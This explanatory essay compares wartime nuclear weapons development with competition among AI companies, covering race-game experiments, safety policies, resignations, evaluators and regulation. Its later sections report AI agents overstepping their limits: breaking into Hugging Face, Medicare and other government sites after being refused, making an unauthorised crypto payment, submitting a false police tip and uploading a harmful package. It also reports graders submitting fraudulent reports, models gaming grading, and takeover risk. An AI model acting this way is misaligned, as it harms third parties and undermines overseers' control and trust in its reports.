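Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself, and compared the results with the choices of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

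People varied much more than copies of a single model did, which is a larger difference than the averages show. A computer program sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People's games included all 11, but Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some models also responded to the stated risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

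The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues added a line describing how much risk the company's executive would accept. Changing that line from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the human players' measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they raced.

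These results matter if executives ask AI systems when to release a product or how much testing to do. A board of ten people would probably disagree about such a question, which might slow a bad decision, whereas ten copies of one model might all give the same answer. Competing companies that consulted the same model could also make the same mistake at once, or all hold back if its advice happened to be cautious. And if an executive describes the company as bold, the model may simply recommend bold choices, which would make it a poor check on the executive's judgment.

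A model can also give a plausible answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and the state after another move 22% of the time. These figures are a reason to test an AI adviser's understanding, but they don't show how often today's best models fail, since larger models may do much better.

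### More companies in the race

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. The results showed no steady trend, although many theoretical models predict that additional competitors reduce safety. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, respectively.

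This is weak evidence against the theory. The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and adding companies also changed the points on offer and the length of the instructions. With three companies, GPT-5.4-nano already chose Unsafe so often that the rate had little room to rise. Nobody has yet run the larger races with people.

### Risks to other people

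Players in these races could lose only their own winnings. At Trinity and Bikini, much of the danger fell on people who had no part in the decision, and an AI accident could also endanger such people. Someone who gambles with £2 of their own might refuse to gamble with a stranger's money, so the results from human players could overstate how readily people would endanger others.

In *Risking Other People's Money* (2020), Andersson, Holm and colleagues paid people to make decisions that put others' money at risk. Participants took more risk when bonuses or pay for outperforming others rewarded it, "without much apparent concern for stakeholders". Some personality traits weakened the effect. However, only money was at stake, and people might be more careful with lives.

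In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But the true effect varied so much between designs that, if the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, such as a game with Safe and Unsafe buttons, could therefore easily produce an unusual result.

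### Comparing survival pressure with investor pressure

None of these experiments compares survival pressure with investor pressure. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) comes closest. Participants withdrew earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and withdrawing too much could bankrupt them. When the most profitable policy made bankruptcy likely, they kept so much cash in reserve that they earned less, apparently because they wanted to survive.

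Fear of ruin made Oprea's participants more cautious, but caution was also the way to survive. They had no rival, so the experiment can't show what people do when waiting is the dangerous choice, as it seemed to be for the physicists who feared a German bomb.

A direct comparison would need at least three versions of the same race, with players assigned to them at random:

- Survival: each player first earns £20, and whoever loses the race forfeits all of it.
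- Investors: the loser keeps the £20, but a programmed investor moves funding to the leader after each round.
- No rival: each player chooses between the same Safe and Unsafe moves alone.

The experimenters would set the payoffs so that an Unsafe move raised a player's expected earnings by the same amount in all three versions. Any difference in behaviour between the versions would then come from the kind of pressure, not from how much money was at stake. In half of the groups, a setback would also cost bystanders part of their pay.

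Halfway through some races, the experimenters could announce that the rival had dropped out or that the funding was now secure. Players who kept choosing Unsafe even after it no longer benefited them would show the same momentum that kept Los Alamos at work after Germany was out of the race. Repeating the study with managers and military officers would show whether experience changes players' choices.

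Such a study would need about 2,200 people in each group it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average that Huber and colleagues found. Fernández Domingos and Han had roughly 100 to 140 people in each version of their experiment.

If players took many more risks under survival pressure than under investor pressure, the wartime record would probably be a misleadingly high estimate of how far investors push AI companies. Similar results under both pressures would suggest that people respond mainly to what they stand to lose, regardless of who threatens to take it. Even then, losing £20 is far less serious than losing a war, and an ethics committee would not approve an experiment with realistic stakes.

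## How AI companies have acted under competition

Experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of the real race, so the most direct evidence on whether the wartime patterns recur in AI is what AI companies have done. The companies partly control that evidence because they choose what to publish. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits passages that some employees can read, and much of what outsiders know about disputes inside OpenAI comes from former employees.

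### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside testers days, instead of months, to look for dangers in a new model. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that testing revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

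Days later OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) noted that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it still used human testers. Automated tests may be just as good as people at finding dangers that someone has already thought of, but they are less likely to find the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to discover.

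Executives who cut testing know that they might miss something, but they don't know what it would be. Shorter testing therefore looks more like Castle Bravo, where planners detonated the bomb before they understood the fallout, than like Hanford, where the parties wrote down the danger and went ahead.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

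The third condition becomes easier to meet as competitors become more careless. If a dangerous model is already on sale, a second one may add little to the total risk, even if both are unacceptable. The fourth condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but the least careful competitor determines that limit.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and that OpenAI had also made its tests for disinformation voluntary. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk that a model with the wrong goals might cause harm inside the company. But the new version did not say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so AI Lab Watch thought it "isn't much of a commitment".

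Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety specialists cannot stop a release themselves. They make recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The doctors at Trinity were in a similar position. The clause on rivals is only a permission, and its existence doesn't prove that OpenAI has used it.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

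According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. Early versions committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and no longer made that promise unconditionally.

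Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the safeguards the company expects to adopt by itself from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the stricter ones, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

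Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

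Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weaker safeguards, which is when a company is most likely to be tempted to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders. The first promise closely resembles how the leading team behaves in the Armstrong model, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve, and Anthropic must explain the comparison in a published report. Compton faced no such requirements when he moved the reactor to Chicago.

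Anthropic has also loosened smaller rules. In its history of the policy, the company admitted that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it released the first model under its stricter security standard, the company decided that the standard did not have to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees able to steal a model added little to the dangers the standard addressed.

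Both changes may have been sensible. But the Trinity planners also raised their radiation limits shortly before a date they wanted to meet, and outsiders cannot tell from the timing alone whether the rule changed because of the deadline in either case.

The timing of safety news can also count in a company's favour. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. An executive thinking only of the share price would have preferred the news to come out in another week, although securities law may have made it risky to withhold.

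GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, but worried that others would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That judgement seems fair. The case is unusually good evidence that competition can weaken a safety rule, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It is weaker evidence of how large that effect is, because blaming rivals is easier than admitting to wanting revenue, and the policy's text doesn't show whether Anthropic has released anything the old policy would have stopped.

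### Resignations and dismissals

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). According to Merchant's *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Coxon said that almost everyone at the two companies saw a decent chance that their systems would "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

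The claim about colleagues was one person's impression, but some of those colleagues spoke up too. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes the resignation reaching the top of the Wall Street Journal's homepage and dozens of politicians calling for new rules.

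By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The Associated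 Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the evidence from the investigation is private. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but it may also use such a rule against an employee it finds inconvenient. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff now hesitate to share information with outside evaluators, outside reviews will cover less, even if the firings were justified.

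Money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Wartime dissenters had far less freedom to speak. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Coxon went public within days. Korbak and the others lost their jobs but could give their side to reporters. Dissenters at AI companies therefore still face consequences, but milder ones, and disclosure, which usually came late in wartime, is much harder to delay. Publicity hasn't given anyone the power to stop a project, though, and each resignation leaves one fewer worried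 person inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

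In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four, all organisations that study AI models, are Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, with which Korbak had been in contact. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could mean that a warning appears only after a model's release, too late to affect it.

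These terms concern access and publication, and they don't appear to let any evaluator halt a training run or a launch. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the evaluators' job as checking that companies keep their safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether models have the right goals. Unlike a bank examiner, who is backed by a government that can close the bank, METR has only its reputation and whatever it is free to publish.

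Anthropic's policy has a separate procedure for outside review of its risk reports, with similar limits. A report must have a full review if it covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust that elects most of the board can also demand a review, public or private, of all or part of a report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company may have made its decision by then. Anthropic says it would like reviews to finish before the board considers the report, but it hasn't promised this.

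Even so, Los Alamos had no embedded outside evaluators. Such evaluators can also see models before release, so they could give competitors the early notice that restraint requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Confidentiality agreements may hinder this, because METR now sees inside both OpenAI and Anthropic but presumably can't tell either company what the other is doing.

### Models that companies held back

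In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It said the model was much better than earlier ones at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was really better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

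Anthropic's restriction is the clearest counterexample to the idea that competition always overrides caution, because the company gave up sales to reduce a hazard it had identified. The restriction lasted about two months, long enough to add protections. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

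Anthropic may also have had other motives for limiting access. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and a company short of computing power might have limited access anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

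The Chinese company Moonshot took a different precaution in October, when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

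Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and did so on 4 November. Anyone can strip a filter from an open-weight model, but restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder, so the method suited an open release. Moonshot probably gave up little commercially. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a month later the model led all open-weight models on a general index of progress. The decision still counts against the claim that Chinese companies would exploit any American caution, because Moonshot accepted a lower score that rivals could use in their advertising.

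### Appeals for a slowdown

Employees asked for restraint before their bosses did. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was public from the first day, unlike Szilard's 1945 petition, but it asked only for tools that might one day make a slowdown possible, and the signatories could keep doing their jobs.

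In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked the website Hugging Face and other targets without anyone asking them to. He proposed evaluators inside every company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

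He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought extra time would have been of little use then, because the models were too weak to show the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers needed to study. He now thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His claim about research is plausible, and it matches the condition in Gan's model that delay helps only if safety work progresses in the meantime. A critic could still object that people can always use this argument to justify building up to the present level first.

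*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis also backed it. President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported the challenge approvingly. Sacks also called the alarm "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). His challenge has some merit, because no law requires Anthropic to train its next model on schedule. The companies' best answer is that one company's restraint achieves little while the others race, as in Gan's model. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together, and Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

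Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself, but also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A sceptic could therefore suspect a commercial motive. But the timing also fits the events Amodei cited, which had become public that summer. The dates fit either explanation, so a better test is what the company then did against its own commercial interest.

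### Amodei's November proposals

At the end of November Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
- The government could pace development more broadly, including by blocking risky training.

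The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. If a new model has a hidden flaw, researchers would have time to look for it before the model could influence its successor. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

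Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

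In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability he fears. Six waits would then add 84 days, or less in practice, because older models could keep working on the next one during each wait. The six-week postponement is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic, although outsiders can't know whether it would have started on time anyway.

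The announcement did not seem to bother investors. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is poor evidence, but it is consistent with investors believing that the delays are too small to matter or hoping that the law would hold back competitors too.

The proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Sacks called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that an industry steers regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting paperwork that a large company can afford and a small one can't. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*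 (2026). The bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and he warned that this would eventually cover many start-ups.

Safety advocates attacked the same bill as too weak. It would have let the government block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points.

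The charge of capture is more convincing for some of the five elements than for others. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, but a mandatory delay for the strongest new models would hurt the leader most and give competitors two or three months to catch up.

### Reasons for building, then and now

In Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Tallarita found reasons why people go on building a technology they fear, and several of them have close modern equivalents. The physicist James Chadwick realised in spring 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable", because other countries would have the same ideas. He started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later, but he went on to lead the British team in the Manhattan Project.

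AI developers make the same argument about competitors. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an engineer who expects disaster but assumes that someone else will build the technology anyway, and so decides to get rich first. Amodei makes the argument about authoritarian states in general rather than Nazi Germany. Trump's slogan about winning resembles another of Tallarita's reasons, the wish for a marker of national power.

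Tallarita also found disbelief among people who understood the danger. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely to happen. Tallarita admits to a similar disbelief about AI, which he has worried about for a decade without changing how he lives. Disbelief is a weaker explanation for Hubinger or Coxon, who stated serious risks openly while they or their colleagues kept working.

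Some reasons for building AI quickly have no good wartime equivalent. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He therefore thinks delay also harms people, an argument that applied to the bomb only for those who thought it would shorten the war. He also argues that a careful company in the lead can pull others towards better practices in a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz objects that a company setting an example in this way is also leading the race to superintelligence.

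Tallarita concludes that superintelligent AI, if it is feasible, will very probably be built for some of the same reasons the atomic bomb was. One history of one successful project is not enough to establish this. German physicists also understood fission, but their government decided against a crash programme in 1942.

A physicist could believe that the bomb was inevitable and still want to wait for better weather at Trinity, because a reason to build something isn't necessarily a reason to build it carelessly. The belief that someone else will go ahead anyway now affects AI companies' safety rules as well as their decisions to build. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewritten policy both allow weaker precautions when competitors take fewer, so each company's expectations about the others partly determine how careful it has to be.

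## Who is harmed, and how far the harm spreads

An AI company that takes fewer precautions because its rivals do also puts at risk people who have no connection to any of these companies. The wartime comparison may be weakest here, because weapons work is thought to have harmed people nearby, whereas AI could harm people anywhere. How far this is true depends on whether the harm comes from accidents during development, ordinary use or a worst-case outcome.

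### Fallout beyond the test sites

Most of the people harmed in building nuclear weapons worked on them or lived close by. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, received fatal doses of radiation nine months apart while handling the same plutonium core. Uranium miners in the American Southwest, many of them Navajo, developed lung cancer from the radon they breathed underground. Fallout from the Trinity test exposed ranchers living downwind, and fallout from the Castle Bravo test exposed islanders downwind.

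Fallout from the Trinity test travelled more than 1,000 miles. In autumn 1945, Kodak customers complained that their X-ray film was fogged. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the fault to packaging from an Indiana mill that had used contaminated river water.

Hydrogen bombs spread fallout over the whole world. Coarse debris falls within a day or so, but a very large explosion lifts finer particles into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash them out. They can stay there for a year or more while winds carry them around the globe. Five countries exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980.

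The dose to any one person was usually small, but billions of people received it. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that the average dose worldwide peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, less than 5% of what people receive from natural sources. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, estimated in 1991 that the tests would have caused about 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000. This estimate assumes that even tiny doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, and the true figure could be much lower. Nobody can identify the victims, because cancers caused by the tests look like any others.

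### Strontium in children's teeth

Strontium-90, one product of these explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pasture, cows ate it with the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones. Its half-life is about 29 years, so it can irradiate the surrounding bone for decades.

Researchers could not take bone from healthy children, but they could collect the milk teeth that children lose. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and during the first year, and its minerals change little afterwards. A tooth that falls out at seven therefore records what the mother and baby ate and drank years earlier. In 1958 a group of scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in teeth. By 1970 their Baby Tooth Survey had collected about 320,000.

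One tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure, so laboratory staff pooled teeth from children born at about the same time. They ground up each batch, separated the strontium and measured its radiation. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported in Science in November 1961 that levels had risen in children born during the early 1950s. Later results showed roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in children born around 1963 as in those born before the large tests.

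That 50-fold rise can't have influenced the test ban treaty of 1963, although popular accounts often use it to explain the treaty, because children born that year kept their milk teeth for years afterwards. Before the treaty, the survey had reported a smaller rise to the public, and many thousands of families had taken part. President Kennedy appealed to the same fear when he defended the treaty on television in July 1963, speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones".

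Other causes may have mattered more to the governments. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous October, and they hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. American and Soviet leaders stopped most of the harm that reached everyone while continuing the arms race.

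### Agents on other people's websites

Most of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were also accidents during development. The companies were training or testing the models internally, but with a connection to the live internet. A bomb test mainly harms people downwind of the site, whereas a model that a Californian company is testing can reach a computer on any continent.

After OpenAI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began publishing other cases of misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, set out a voluntary system for reporting such cases and came with six reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found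 or disclosed them months later.

OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website that had at first refused it access. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. On 26 June, a third model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

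The models' written reasoning in these cases is more worrying than the damage. In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, that reasoning included the question of whether the model's actions were ethical, but the model carried on. A second model that graded the hospital research accepted some of the results. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it also rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's graders tried to submit fraudulent reports.

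### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began early on 19 June, local time, after OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

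OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and testing runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after the email.

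This disclosure was late for different reasons than wartime disclosures were, since no official had classified anything. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice what its model had done. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI then waited because it wanted more facts, and that it should have spoken much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government's handling added more than a week to the delay.

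The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

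OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on at least five Australian government websites, including Medicare's. By early October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude models, which ran commands on a server they should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data or on their own web access. Some of the sites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and told the agencies and the White House.

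Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The department was Philadelphia's (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

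Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI has also blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If these barriers hold, they should keep more accidents inside the companies, much as moving nuclear tests underground contained most of the fallout.

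The public still depends on the companies for nearly all of this information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on public reports, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or didn't detect. Residents of St Louis could collect teeth to test for fallout without asking the weapons laboratories. A website's owner may find traces of an intrusion in their own records, but the evidence of which model did it, and why, is usually in the developer's files.

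### Why software harm crosses borders

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, nearly all of them in or around those two cities. By contrast, more than a billion people around the world use AI, and a flaw in a popular model is present wherever people use that model. The benefits are widespread too, so many of the people exposed to the risk also gain from the technology, unlike those who lived downwind of the nuclear tests at Bikini.

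AI can harm even people who have never used it, because programmers in every country build software from the same free components. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems while working on hacking exercises. One model had uploaded a harmful package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Anyone who installed the package, in any country, could have been affected.

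An ordinary software accident gives some idea of the possible scale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and airlines had to cancel thousands of flights.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not open weights that people have already copied. The copies don't decay as strontium-90 does, although people may lose interest in them as better models appear, and defenders have time to prepare for what the old models can do.

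Software can therefore spread harm faster than the wind spread fallout, and distance limits it less. But widespread harm can still be minor, as in the disclosed incidents of 2026, which crossed many borders and apparently did little damage.

### The worst case

The usual contrast between local nuclear harm and global AI harm fails in the worst case. Los Alamos physicists ruled out a bomb igniting the atmosphere, but a large nuclear war could devastate countries that took no part in it. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

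The two worst cases differ more in how they might begin. Someone has to order a nuclear attack, even if in response to a false alarm, but AI developers could lose control of a system without anyone intending an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as the new danger in an old kind of rivalry, and calls the AI race one that "all humanity could lose". Earlier arms races could also end in defeat or war, but in this one, as Grace argued, the winner may be the AI itself.

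Some people who know the technology well think this is fairly likely. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

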